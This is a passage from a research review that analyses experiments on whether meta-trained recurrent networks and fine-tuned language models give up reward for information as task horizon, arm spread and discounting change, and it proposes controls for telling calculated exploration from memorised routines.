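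If a network gets no cue about the horizon or arm spread, a lack of change in its exploration would mean little. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before an agent settles on its policy, to which it can adapt, from changes made afterward without its knowledge. Secretly extending a task for a frozen network is a change of the second kind, and even a Bayes-optimal agent could not respond to it. Similarly, a network can partly infer the arm spread from its rewards during a task, but on the first pull it has no information about that task's spread unless the experimenter provides a cue.

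The most demanding test takes the same network outside its training range. For example, a network trained on horizons from 5 to 50 might be given a horizon of 200, or a wider arm spread than any in its training. The results are evidence about whether the network computes what information is worth or recalls a response that worked in training.

### Measuring what the agent gives up

Total reward is easy to record but is a poor measure of exploration cost. An agent collects more reward in a longer task whatever it does, and a network may earn more only because it is better at exploiting what it has learned. Dubois and colleagues found that people with six draws earned more per draw overall than people with only one, but less on their first draw, and only the lower first reward reflected exploration cost.

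A high score also doesn't show that an agent is sensitive to the horizon. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (2026) proves that Thompson sampling makes, on average, at most twice as many mistakes (pulls of any arm other than the best) as the best possible policy. This holds even when the horizon is random and the agent does not learn it in advance. A network could therefore come fairly close to the optimum by this measure while ignoring how much time is left.

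Counting exploratory pulls has different problems. The count sometimes falls when information is worth more, it treats a pull that loses a tenth of a point the same as one that loses ten points, and it includes pulls the agent made by accident.

A better measure is the largest loss the agent will accept on its first free choice. Psychologists estimate this with the Horizon Task, which Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions*. A person plays two slot machines that give between 1 and 100 points. The experimenter dictates the first four plays, so the person sees either two results from each machine or one from the first and three from the second. Then the person makes either one free choice or six. Because the experimenter controls what the person knows beforehand, the first free choice is comparable across horizons.

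When one machine is less familiar, the chance of choosing it is modeled as

$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\dfrac{\Delta R+A}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)}$$

if the person has no preference for the left or right machine. Here Δ*R* is how much higher the less familiar machine's average has been so far, *A* is the information bonus in points and σ is the amount of noise in the decision. If *A* is 5, the person is equally likely to choose either machine when the less familiar one has paid 5 points less on average. An optimal agent's *A* should rise with the horizon and be zero when one choice remains.

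Noise needs a separate estimate because it can look like information seeking. Suppose the less familiar machine has paid 8 points less and the person places no value on information, so the information bonus is zero. Doubling the noise σ from 4 to 8 raises the model's probability of choosing that machine from 20% to 33%. Games with two results from each machine help to separate the two effects, since neither choice is then more informative. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* measures random exploration by the change in choices of the lower-paying machine in those games. Feng and colleagues report that both the bonus and the noise increase with the horizon in people, so a study of trained networks should report both as well.

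A related regression can identify which rule an agent's choices resemble. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* predicts choices from the difference in the arms' estimated averages, the difference in the agent's uncertainty about them, and the difference in averages divided by total uncertainty. Plain noise gives weight only to the first term, a UCB rule to the first two, and Thompson sampling only to the third. The regression has no term for the number of choices left, so researchers would have to fit it separately at each horizon and compare the weights.

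### A control in which information is useless

An agent might give up reward for information because training left it with a general preference for uncertain options. With one choice left, nothing it learns can improve a later choice, so any remaining preference for uncertain options must come from something other than the information's usefulness. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* therefore uses games with a single free choice as a baseline. Subtracting the baseline removes the effect of a person's general liking or dislike for uncertain options.

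That control is too easy for a network with a horizon cue, which may have learned to explore less whenever the cue is small, regardless of whether it could use the information. A stronger control keeps the horizon long but makes the information useless. The experimenter could redraw every arm's average after the first pull, dictate all later choices, or set the known arm's reward so high that no single result would make the agent switch.

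Kenton and colleagues use the same idea to tell what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. In their example, a mouse walks on ice and adjusts its choice to the chance of slipping. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops adjusting, which indicates that position mattered only as a way to get cheese. By the same reasoning, an agent that seeks information for later reward should stop giving anything up for it once it no longer affects that reward. The test is fair only if the agent knows about the change, either from a cue or from experience.

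The opposite control offers useful information in a dull form. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring someday. At the start, the agent can either learn whether the alarm will ever ring, after which the machine's display stays blank, or keep a display of random digits and colors that reveal nothing about the alarm. An agent that collects a standard bonus for rarely seen observations always chooses the random display if it has 64 steps or more, so a strong attraction to novelty can lead an agent away from information.

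Researchers have built similar controls for language models. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) includes 17 scenarios, out of 74, in which neither available test of a collaborator could reduce later costs, even if the test were free. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) goes further by making some information harmful. The agent may read records before traveling back in time to change an event, and two prompts that differ in a single paragraph give different rules for reading. Reading only informs the agent under the first rule, but under the second the agent can no longer change anything it has read about. In one story under the second rule, an unnecessary look at a photo lowers the best possible chance of success from 100% to 30%.

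Zhang also includes stories in which the agent must read a record to do well, so an agent that simply reads less will fail those stories. Trained networks need the same check. A network that stops exploring when information is useless should still explore when it is useful and everything else is the same.

### Whether a graded response could be memorized

A network could pass most of these tests without calculating whether exploration is worthwhile. During training, it might have memorized one response for each value of the cue, such as no test pulls at horizon 20, two at 100 and ten at 1,000. Training rewards any response that works, so memorized responses would do as well as calculated ones. If the network had also memorized responses for tasks with useless information, it would pass the control that uses those tasks too.

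Within the training range, behavior alone cannot rule out that the agent is looking up memorized actions. Even an optimal policy can be written as a table that gives an action for every combination of beliefs and remaining choices. Gittins published some of his index values as a table, and an agent that looked up the right entries would act optimally without calculating any values. It is therefore more useful to test how far the agent's response extends beyond the cases that training covered.

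New combinations of familiar conditions can help show whether a network has memorized its responses. Ten values each of horizon, arm spread, reward noise and the reward given up for information make 10,000 combinations. Researchers could train a network on a few hundred of them and test it on the rest, especially where copying the nearest training case would give the wrong answer. They could also present useless information only at short horizons during training, then test it at long ones. A network with a memorized response to the horizon cue would still give up reward for the information. One that didn't might only have learned never to give up reward for useless information, so combinations that call for giving up an intermediate amount provide stronger evidence.

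Limiting the network's capacity would also help distinguish memorization from a learned rule. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* trains networks under a cap on the number of bits needed to store their weights. A long list of separate responses takes more bits to store than a compact rule. If a tightly limited network still responded correctly to thousands of untrained combinations, memorization would be a much less plausible explanation.

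Failure outside the training range is harder to interpret. A network that does compute the value of information may still fail when a cue is ten times larger than any it saw in training, only because the number is unfamiliar. Success at a longer horizon is also inconclusive, because the optimal exploration cost rises slowly with horizon and a network could extrapolate a smooth curve without computing the value of information. Correct responses to many new combinations of horizon and information value are stronger evidence than a correct response to one extreme input.

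A memorized response would still be evidence that training favors information according to its usefulness, because that is how the network would have memorized the right responses. It would not show that the network will seek information when a new situation makes it useful, which is what Bostrom predicts advanced agents will do.

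## Networks trained separately for each horizon and arm spread

The least demanding dose-response test trains a separate network for each condition and compares the results. Lange and Sprekeler ran an early systematic version, posted in 2020 and published in 2022 at AAAI, a large AI conference. They wanted to know which behaviors evolution should build in and which it should leave to learning, and they used the outer loop of meta-RL as a stand-in for evolution. Their networks are tiny by current standards, but few later experiments vary horizon, arm spread and reward noise together, as theirs did.

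The main experiment used the bandit with one sure arm that pays 0 and one uncertain arm that averages −1 across tasks. Lange and Sprekeler trained networks separately at each point on a grid of arm spreads and noise levels, and repeated this for several horizons. Each map of the results covers 400 trained networks, with values averaged over five training runs and 100 test tasks.

Every network was an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what its memory keeps, and had 48 units. At each step it received its previous action, the resulting reward, and a timestamp that increased during the task. A network trained only on 100-pull tasks can work out from the timestamp how many pulls remain, so it needs no separate horizon input. The networks also received no input for arm spread or noise, which were constant throughout each network's training, so the weights could adapt to them.

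### Why each exploratory pull costs one point

Counting pulls of the uncertain arm would greatly overstate exploration in an ordinary task from this bandit. When a task has 100 pulls and the spread and noise are both 1, an agent that makes two test pulls finds the arm promising in 11% of tasks, and in those tasks uses it for the remaining 98 pulls. It therefore pulls the uncertain arm about 13 times per task on average, only two of which are tests.

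Lange and Sprekeler avoided this problem by testing the frozen networks on bandits in which the uncertain arm's average reward was exactly −1. Each pull of that arm then loses one point on average compared with the sure arm, so the number of pulls equals the expected number of points a network gives up. The networks received no advance information about the change, so they began each test task behaving as they had been trained to.

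The measure also counts some mistaken exploitation, because a run of lucky rewards can make a bad arm look good. With a spread and noise of 1, this happens after two test pulls in 1.7% of test tasks. If an agent then pulled the uncertain arm for the rest of the 100-pull task, its average count across all test tasks would be 3.7 instead of 2. An agent that kept updating its estimate would soon leave the arm, so its average would be closer to 2.

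The count includes random choices, so a network that pulled the uncertain arm on a random 2% of its choices would also average two pulls per 100. Lange and Sprekeler recorded how unpredictable the networks' choices were at each step. In a network that had learned to explore, the unpredictability almost vanished after an initial phase. This pattern matches early testing followed by commitment, and constant random noise would not produce it.

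A test pull reduced reward by the same amount in every cell of the grid. The experiment therefore varies the value of information but does not show how a network would respond if that amount changed.

### The boundary moves with the horizon

The trained networks fell into two groups, as the calculated optimum does. They tested the uncertain arm and then chose when the arm spread was wide relative to the noise, but took the sure arm from the start when the spread was narrow or the rewards were too noisy. At longer horizons, they also explored with noisier rewards and narrower spreads, which again matches the optimum.

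Training produced exploration only where it was worthwhile, which rules out one version of the fixed-routine reading, that meta-RL gives every network the same exploratory habit regardless of its value. But each network was trained in only one condition and could still be running a fixed routine suited to that condition, so the result is evidence about the training process more than about the trained networks.

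The map is also evidence against Thompson sampling as a general description of these networks, although the shift with horizon is weaker evidence than it looks. A Thompson sampler ignores the horizon when it chooses, but a longer task gives it more chances to draw an optimistic guess. With a spread and noise of 1 and an uncertain arm whose true average is −1, it would typically pull that arm about four times in 100 choices and eight times in 1,000, so exploration counted over the whole task would double. Counting only pulls in the first few choices would remove this effect.

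Reward noise distinguishes Thompson sampling from optimal exploration more clearly. A Thompson sampler's first choice does not depend on reward noise, and noisier rewards make it explore for longer because its beliefs take longer to settle. When noise was high enough, the trained networks stopped exploring altogether, as an optimal agent would.

Lange and Sprekeler also found that internal activity in a network that explored settled into one of two stable patterns, depending on which arm was better, while activity in a network that did not explore settled into a single pattern. The exploring network therefore used what it learned from its early pulls in later choices, rather than making those pulls only out of leftover habit. But a routine of testing and then choosing would also end in two patterns, so this evidence does not favor either reading.

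Testing the frozen networks that never explored could hardly have shown a graded response, because they only ever received the sure arm's reward of 0. Making the uncertain arm far better would not have changed their inputs.

### A smooth average from all-or-none networks

Averages over several networks can hide differences between them. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks under the same conditions, near the boundary between exploring and not exploring, and found that some explored while others never did.

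Suppose 300 of 1,000 such networks make four test pulls each and the other 700 make none, for an average of 1.2 pulls. If 600 networks explore at a somewhat longer horizon, again with four pulls each, the average doubles to 2.4. A plot of the averages would show exploration rising smoothly with the value of information, even though each exploring network still makes four pulls and only the share of networks that learned to explore has changed.

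The optimal test length can also jump, as it does from zero to 12 pulls when the spread is 0.5, so an abrupt change is not by itself evidence of a fixed routine. But an optimal agent would always make the same choice in the same conditions, apart from ties. A split among identically trained networks must come from chance events in training, such as random starting weights or task order.

Near the boundary, choosing correctly adds very little reward. With 50 pulls and a spread and noise of 1, the best fixed test is a single pull, which raises the expected total by only 0.23 points. The total reward of an agent following that plan varies from task to task with a standard deviation of about 12 points, so the uncertainty in its average reward would take around 2,600 tasks to fall to the size of the gain. Each of these networks trained on 30,000 tasks and kept changing as it trained, so training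 could easily have left some of them on the wrong side of the boundary.

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, describe a training failure that could produce the same split. Their bandit is similar, with one arm that always gives a reward of 0.5 and others that average 0 across tasks. An untrained network does not reliably return to an excellent arm after finding it, so exploring lowers its total reward and it learns to stop exploring. It then can't learn to use what it discovers, so exploring never becomes worthwhile.

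Norman and Clune trained five networks with RL², the method Lange and Sprekeler used. Four learned to pull only the sure arm and collected 50 points in 100 pulls. The fifth earned about 80, judging from the published average, well short of the 123 points Thompson sampling earned. When Norman and Clune lowered the sure arm's reward to 0, so that exploring no longer meant giving anything up, RL² earned a high total reward and explored much as standard bandit algorithms do. The networks could explore, but the immediate loss had kept training from finding the better strategy.

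Norman and Clune's own method avoids this problem by training one policy only to explore and another only to exploit, then combining them after training. It earned 128 points on the same bandit. The combined agent explores for a fixed number of episodes (single pulls in the bandit), and a search after training picks the number that maximizes total reward. That number therefore depends on the horizon even though the agent runs a fixed schedule, which shows that sensitivity to the horizon can come from the training procedure alone.

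The trap also complicates the main result, since the boundary could move partly because networks trained at long horizons escape the trap more easily. In the bandit of Lange and Sprekeler, suppose a half-trained network makes two test pulls but acts on what it learned in only some of its later choices, taking the sure arm in the rest. If the spread and noise are both 1 and there are 100 pulls, it must use the information in at least 47% of later choices to recover the two points it lost by testing. With 1,000 pulls, 5% is enough. A longer training horizon therefore makes exploration more valuable to a skilled network and also lets exploration increase total reward much earlier in training.

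A network that stays with the sure arm near the boundary may never have learned to use information, so its behavior is poor evidence that it has compared the reward lost by exploring with the benefit. Later experiments should report how many networks explored and, separately, how much reward those networks gave up to do so. If the second number rose with the training horizon, it would show that longer horizons lead exploring networks to give up more reward, which an average over all networks cannot show.

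### A maze with safe and uncertain rewards

Bandits are unusually simple, so Lange and Sprekeler repeated the horizon comparison in a maze of six by six squares. An agent starts in the bottom left corner and moves one square at a time. Three invisible goals give rewards of different sizes:

- The smallest reward is in the same place in every task.
- The medium reward is in one of five places, which changes from task to task.
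- The largest reward is in one of 11 places along the outer edge.

When the agent reaches a goal, it collects the reward and returns to the starting corner, and it can then collect the same reward again. If the largest reward is equally likely to be in any of the 11 places, an agent that checks them one at a time finds it on the sixth check on average. The agent could have used those steps to collect the small reward, so searching has an exploration cost here too.

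Networks trained on short tasks walked repeatedly to the small reward. Those trained on longer tasks searched the possible locations of the medium reward, and those trained on the longest tasks searched for the largest. The long-horizon networks also avoided stepping on the less valuable goals, which would have sent them back to the start. After finding the largest reward, they took a shorter route to it than they had while searching.

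All of these comparisons used 100-step test tasks, whatever the length of the training tasks. A network trained on 10-step tasks kept returning to the small reward for all 100 steps, although it had ample time to look for something better. The difference between networks therefore came from their training, not from the test conditions.

As in the bandit, training favored search when searching could increase the total reward. The maze adds evidence that this also happens outside two-armed choices, and the shorter return route shows that long-horizon networks used the location they had discovered. The search itself may still be a fixed routine, since a network could sweep the outer squares in the same order in every task and still find the largest reward, take the shortest way back to it and produce the same averages. Lange and Sprekeler measured where the agents went and how much reward they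 collected, but not how large a guaranteed reward each network would give up to search, so the maze results don't provide an exploration cost in points.

The networks' remaining randomness was mainly in squares from which two moves led to the goal equally quickly, where choosing at random does not delay reaching the goal. This suggests that they had learned the layout of the maze and that their wandering was not simply noise.

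### Networks tested at the wrong horizon

Lange and Sprekeler tested maze networks at horizons other than the one each was trained on. Reward per step fell as the gap between training and test horizons grew, whether the test tasks were shorter or longer.

A fixed routine would have this effect. In the bandit where the arm spread and noise are both 1, two test pulls are best in a 100-pull task. An agent that made the same two pulls in a 10-pull task would lose 1.65 points on average, while one that never explored would lose nothing. In a 1,000-pull task, the two pulls would gain 41 points, while a longer test would gain 62.

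But the networks received no cue that directly gave the new number of steps, and without one even a Bayes-optimal agent could not have adjusted. The transfer test therefore shows that training at one horizon does not give a network a strategy that works at every horizon, but not whether the network would have adjusted if given the new horizon. Experiments that give one agent a horizon cue test this directly.

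Language models transferred better in newer work, at least in total reward. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen 2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-armed bandits of 50 pulls. Some versions learned by reinforcement learning and others by copying worked examples from a UCB rule. Before each choice, a model received each arm's pull count and average reward so far, but not the number of pulls remaining. The trained models still performed well on average in tasks up to six times longer than those in training, and overall they came close to UCB and Thompson sampling.

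The trained models were more likely than the original ones to give up on the best arm early and never return to it. Some models trained to imitate UCB earned more than UCB itself because they dropped an arm sooner after a few poor results. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gains often came from greedier exploitation. Dropping an arm early does less harm with 50 pulls than with 300 because fewer pulls remain, so a model that had adjusted to the longer task should have waited longer before dropping one. A model can therefore earn good average reward at a new horizon without adjusting its exploration to it.

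Lange and Sprekeler did find one clear case of a single network responding to the time remaining. When too few steps were left to reach the distant goal it had been using, the network switched to the small reward nearby. Its weights did not change, so the switch came from how it used its inputs, including the timestamp. This is the study's best evidence that the network takes the remaining time into account.

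By the time of the switch, however, the network knew where both rewards were, so it was choosing the one it could still reach, not deciding whether to gather information. It accounted for the remaining time when comparing two known rewards, but it might not do so when comparing a known reward with something it could learn. A simple rule could also produce the switch, such as heading for the small reward from a certain timestamp onward. Researchers could test for such a rule by placing the network at different distances from the goal and checking whether it switches earlier when the goal is farther away. They could also give it an unfamiliar maze late in a task and check whether it searches less.

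### Training settings that could shape the result

Two settings changed during the training of the bandit networks, and both affect exploration.

One was an entropy bonus, an extra term in the training objective that favors unpredictable choices. Its weight fell linearly from 1 to 0.005 over the 30,000 training tasks. At a weight of 1, the bonus alone would lead a network to pull an arm about 27% of the time even if each pull lost one point and taught it nothing. At the final weight, the network would almost never pull that arm. The bonus is therefore unlikely to account for the exploration that remained at the end of training, but it gave every network much early experience with the uncertain arm. Lange and Sprekeler found the gradual reduction crucial for training. They also suggest that it may partly explain why all their networks behaved randomly at first and only later divided into explorers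 and non-explorers.

The other setting was the discount factor γ, which rose from 0.4 to 0.999 over the first 27,000 tasks. At 0.4, all future pulls together count for two-thirds of a present one. With a spread of 3, even a pull that revealed the uncertain arm's average exactly would have a discounted benefit of only about 0.5 points, less than the one point lost. Early training therefore penalized exploration even in conditions where it would eventually be worthwhile. By the time the discount factor reached its final value, the entropy bonus had lost about 90% of its weight, and only 3,000 training tasks remained. A network that had stopped exploring by then had little time to learn to explore again, and its choices had little random variation to learn from.

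In later work, Jiang and colleagues trained separate language-model agents with different discounts on reward from later attempts at a task, and report that counting later reward more heavily encourages exploration. The discount that gave the highest success rate differed between environments. In the bandit experiment, the final discount factor of 0.999 has little effect on a 100-pull task, where the rewards still count as much as 95 undiscounted ones. In a 1,000-pull task they would count as only 632, so the discount would weaken the effect of very long horizons.

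Every bandit network had the same schedules, so the schedules alone cannot explain why networks trained on longer tasks explored more. They could still have affected where the boundary fell and how many networks near it learned to explore. Holding the number of training tasks constant also gave the long-horizon networks more practice. Over 30,000 tasks, a network makes ten times as many choices with 100 pulls per task as with 10. Some of the horizon effect could therefore reflect greater skill at using information. A replication could check this by matching the total number of pulls, keeping both schedules constant and training until behavior stops changing.

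### The closest recent experiments

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full grid of horizons, spreads and noise levels with either transformers or recurrent networks. Rentschler and Roberts trained transformers on bandits with different average numbers of episodes, but compared total reward and did not measure exploration cost.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) is the closest transformer experiment, but it has a different design. It trained a model to identify a hidden target by calling tools that return noisy clues. Each call reduces the reward for a correct answer, and the model can answer at any time. Tasks differ in how much each tool reduces the reward, how reliable its clues are, the budget and the maximum number of calls, so no fixed sequence of calls can be right for all of them. The model receives this information at the start of each task.

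When the training reward depended only on the final outcome, the model's choices were closer to the Bayes-optimal policy than to any of three simpler rules. When training instead rewarded the immediate progress from each call, the choices were closest to the one-step lookahead rule. As Wu and colleagues raised the weight on a call's later progress from 0 to 1, the model's choices shifted from the one-step rule toward the optimal policy, with the crossover between 0.5 and 0.7.

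These results show that a transformer can learn to gather information near-optimally under many conditions with one set of weights, which separately trained networks cannot show. They don't show whether transformers trained at a single horizon would split into explorers and non-explorers near the boundary, as the recurrent networks did.

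## Changing how long information stays useful and how much later reward counts in training

For a network to learn from reward alone that information is worth a loss, the information must stay true long enough to be useful, and training must give weight to later reward. Rentschler and Roberts varied both conditions in experiments posted in August 2025. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, by Q-learning, in which a network learns to predict the reward that will follow each possible action. In tests, the network takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

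Rentschler and Roberts's main task is a bandit with three arms, each giving a reward of 1 or 0. After every pull, there is a 1 in *n* chance that the program replaces all three arms with new ones. Information about an arm therefore stays useful for *n* pulls on average, and they set *n* to 30, 10, 3 and 1. Since the chance of a change is the same after every pull, the expected number of pulls left before a change stays the same. The design therefore compares average horizons and does not test whether a network responds to having fewer choices left.

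The training objective also narrows the range of horizons from thirtyfold to less than eightfold. Each pull counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it, on top of the chance that the task has ended by then. The current and future pulls together count as much as 7.7 undiscounted pulls when *n* is 30, 5.3 when it is 10, 2.5 when it is 3 and 1 when it is 1. An optimal agent would therefore give up only moderately more reward for information when *n* is 30 than when it is 10.

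### Scores rise with the horizon for every method

The table gives the average reward on a scale where 0 is choosing at random and 1 is always pulling the best arm. The last column is calculated for an agent that has correct beliefs and always pulls the arm with the highest expected reward on the next pull. The calculation assumes that success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that each task lasts exactly the stated number of pulls.

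| Mean pulls per task | Trained network | Thompson sampling | Correct beliefs, always greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | at least 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | at least 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | 0 |

The rise in the network's score, which Rentschler and Roberts take as confirmation that exploration needs tasks that last, does not show that the network gives up more immediate reward for information as tasks get longer. In a longer task, any method that learns has more pulls on which to use what it has learned. Thompson sampling ignores the horizon, yet its score rises even more than the network's between 3 pulls and 30. The score of ε-greedy, which explores by constant random noise, rises from 0.147 to 0.499, almost as much as the network's.

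The scores are also less exact than they look. With one pull per task, no method can do better or worse than random choice on average, yet Thompson sampling scored −0.066, which is further from zero than its stated margin of 0.041. Cutting the network's memory from 1,024 tokens (the units in which it reads its history) to 256 raised its score in the 30-pull condition from 0.704 to 0.792. But at 32 tokens the score fell to about zero, which supports the claim that the network needs a record of past rewards.

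The greedy agent in the last column never gives up expected reward, yet it outscores Thompson sampling at 3, 10 and 30 pulls. All three arms start with an expected reward of 0.5. If the first pull fails, the estimate for that arm drops to 1/3, so the agent switches to an untried arm even though it ignores future reward. If the first pull succeeds, the estimate rises to 2/3 and the agent stays. Its second pull earns 0.583 on average, while Thompson sampling's earns 0.528 because it leaves a successful arm half the time.

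The trained network's scores are close to the greedy agent's at every horizon. A network that tries new arms only when the current one does poorly could produce these scores, and switching this way has no exploration cost when all the arms start out equally promising.

### Exploration with no weight on later reward

Rentschler and Roberts expected exploration to disappear when they set the weight on reward from later episodes to zero. In the bandit, where each pull is an episode, this meant training the network to predict only the next pull's reward. They report that it kept exploring with no appreciable loss of performance, but they give no score for this condition.

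They explain the result with what they call pseudo-Thompson sampling:

1. With no weight on later pulls, the network's output for each arm is a prediction of that arm's immediate reward.
2. If the output were the exact expected reward, the network would always pull the arm that looks best, which they do not count as exploring.
3. A transformer's output also depends on the details of the long record in its input, including details that have nothing to do with the arm's quality. Small differences in that record can move the prediction up or down much as a random draw would.
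4. If these movements are large when the network knows little about an arm and small when it knows a lot, picking the highest prediction works much like Thompson sampling.
5. As rewards accumulate, the predictions settle and so do the choices.

As evidence, Rentschler and Roberts measured how much the network's choices varied across repeated runs with the same three arms. The choices varied widely at first and became more uniform as the network gained experience. The researchers describe the mechanism as empirical, without a theoretical foundation.

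They write that sampling from the distribution of likely rewards would amount to Thompson sampling, but that is true only if the agent samples from its beliefs about each arm's average reward. An agent that sampled individual rewards would never settle on the better arm. If one arm succeeded 60% of the time and another 50%, it would still pick the worse one on 45% of pulls after a million observations. The fall in variation that they measured fits sampling from beliefs about averages and rules out sampling individual rewards.

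This explanation also fits the greedy agent. On the first pull, the three predictions are nearly tied, so trivial differences in the input decide the choice and repeated runs diverge. After some rewards, the predictions are no longer tied and most runs settle on a good arm. The explanation doesn't require the size of the variation to match the network's uncertainty. That match is the demanding part of the pseudo-Thompson account, and Rentschler and Roberts did not check it.

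Three features of the design make the two accounts hard to separate.

The network learned from the recorded results of a program that pulled arms at random. It therefore practiced on histories in which every arm had already received a fair number of pulls, and it gave up no reward to get them. Norman and Clune's networks stopped exploring during training, which could not happen here because the network never chose its own training data. In tests, the history came increasingly from the network's own choices, so some of the variation could be prediction error on unfamiliar histories.

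The tests did not begin with an empty record either. Before each one, Rentschler and Roberts filled the network's input with the results of random actions. Repeated runs started from different random records, so some of the early variation came from those records. If any of the results concerned the arms in the test, the network also learned about those arms without having to explore them.

And they used total reward to measure exploration, which cannot distinguish an agent that paid for information from one that got it free.

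A test with one known arm would distinguish the competing explanations. Suppose one arm is known to succeed 60% of the time, and the other is untried and equally likely to have any success rate. The greedy agent never tries the second arm. Thompson sampling tries it on the first pull in 40% of tasks, whatever the horizon. According to the break-even values for undiscounted tasks, the optimal agent tries it with four pulls left but not with three. Rentschler and Roberts could run this test on the networks they already have.

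On either account, exploration is weaker evidence that a network seeks information for the sake of later reward. Here the weight changes never took later reward into account, so later benefit cannot be why the behavior emerged. If the network is greedy, this problem affects only cases where exploring sacrifices no expected reward. If it resembles a Thompson sampler, the problem also affects cases where exploring does sacrifice expected reward, because Thompson samplers accept such losses. Someone who saw the network give up reward early and earn more later would easily conclude that it was exploring to gain useful information.

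The zero-weight network is therefore a useful control. Researchers could train two networks that differ only in the weight on later reward, with that weight set to zero in one, and compare the largest loss each accepts for an informative pull. Any loss the zero-weight network accepts must have a source other than training on later reward, so only the additional loss the other network accepts is evidence of that training's effect. The eleven-arm task of Wang and colleagues would suit this comparison well because neither a greedy agent nor a Thompson sampler would choose its informative arm.

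### Where the weight on later reward did matter

The second task was Frozen Lake, a small grid in which an agent walks from a start square to a goal and fails if it steps into a hole. Reaching the goal on step *t* gives a reward of 1/*t*, so shorter routes score higher. The grid stays the same for *n* episodes on average. The network scored 0.408 ± 0.089 with the weight on later episodes set to zero and 0.670 ± 0.074 with the weight restored, and these ranges do not overlap.

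Rentschler and Roberts suggest that pseudo-Thompson sampling works less well here because the network has to represent uncertainty about a whole sequence of moves. The reward structure may be another reason. Setting the weight to zero removes credit for later episodes but not for later steps in the same episode, so training still rewards the network for searching for a goal it has not found. Once the network knows a six-step route, it can get 0.167 per episode by repeating it. Looking for a four-step route could lose it that reward for one episode, while finding one would add 0.083 to every later episode, so training favors the search only if it counts later episodes.

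That would mean giving up reward to explore, but the scores do not show that it happened, because credit for later episodes also changes what the network learns to predict and might improve route-finding in general. The record of where the agents walked is ambiguous. In ten runs on one grid, they spent 85% of their steps during the first three episodes on the start square and the square next to it. From the eighth episode on, they went farther and hardly ever fell into a hole. Rentschler and Roberts note that some agents walked into walls repeatedly, some never found the goal, and others found it early by chance and then stopped exploring.

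Scores in Frozen Lake also rose with the number of episodes per grid, from −0.050 at 1 episode to 0.254 at 3, 0.441 at 10 and 0.670 at 30. As in the bandit, longer tasks leave more time to benefit from what the agent has already learned, in this case a route, so the rise does not measure exploration.

### Three attempts and a discount between them

LaMer, the method of Jiang and colleagues, appeared in December 2025 and at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2026. It makes the weight on later reward an explicit setting. The agent, built on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, gets up to three attempts at a task, all from the same starting state. It stops as soon as it succeeds. Training credits an action at step *t* of attempt *n* with

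$$G^{(n)}_t=g^{(n)}_t+\sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1}\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\,g^{(m)}_0$$

where *N* is the number of attempts, counted from 0. The first term is the reward from that step to the end of the same attempt. The sum adds the reward of each later attempt, multiplied by the discount γ<sub>traj</sub> once for every attempt in between. At the default of 0.6, a first success on the second attempt counts for 60% of one on the first, and a first success on the third attempt for 36%, leaving aside a smaller discount within each attempt.

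Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with several standard methods that train on single attempts, and the table shows the strongest. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, MineSweeper requires the agent to open every safe square on a board with hidden mines, and Webshop is a simulated online store.

| Task | Training | Solved after 1 attempt | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Single attempts | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
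| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | Single attempts | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | Single attempts | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer does worse on the first attempt and much better overall, as an agent would if it gave up early reward to gain information. By these figures, LaMer's total discounted reward is higher than the other agent's only if the discount factor is above about 0.36 in MineSweeper and about 0.33 in Webshop. Below those values, the early losses outweigh the later gains.

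The first-attempt loss has a more ordinary explanation, though. To keep the comparison fair, Jiang and colleagues gave both methods 24 attempts per task in each training step. The standard method made 24 independent first attempts, while LaMer made eight series of up to three attempts, so LaMer had a third as much practice at first attempts. The loss also depends on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, LaMer solved 47.7% of MineSweeper boards on the first attempt against 39.1% for the standard method, a gain of 8.6 points compared with a loss of 7.9 points with Qwen.

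An agent can also do better on later attempts without seeking information, because varying its approach gives it more chances to find a solution by luck. LaMer solved 44% of MineSweeper boards on the first attempt, 40% of the remaining boards on the second, and 24% of those left after that. An agent that varied its attempts but remembered nothing could produce a similar pattern, since the easier boards would tend to be solved first. Giving the standard agent a record of its earlier attempts raised its final MineSweeper score only from 55.1% to 60.4%, so LaMer's advantage does not come from memory alone. Testing the trained LaMer agent with its memory erased between attempts would show how much it gains from information found in earlier attempts. Jiang and colleagues compared three kinds of memory but did not test the agent with an empty one.

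### What the discount ablation measured

Jiang and colleagues also trained agents with discounts from 0.3 to 0.9. An intermediate value such as 0.6 gave the highest final success rate in Sokoban and Webshop, while in MineSweeper a higher value such as 0.9 did best. They plot the results as curves and give exact success rates only for the default, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

The best discount depends on the task, but the value of information is probably not the reason. The best discount was higher for MineSweeper, where hidden mines make early discoveries useful, than for Sokoban, where everything is visible from the start. That difference is consistent with the value of information mattering, but the Webshop result is not, because Webshop hides a lot from the agent and 0.6 still worked best.

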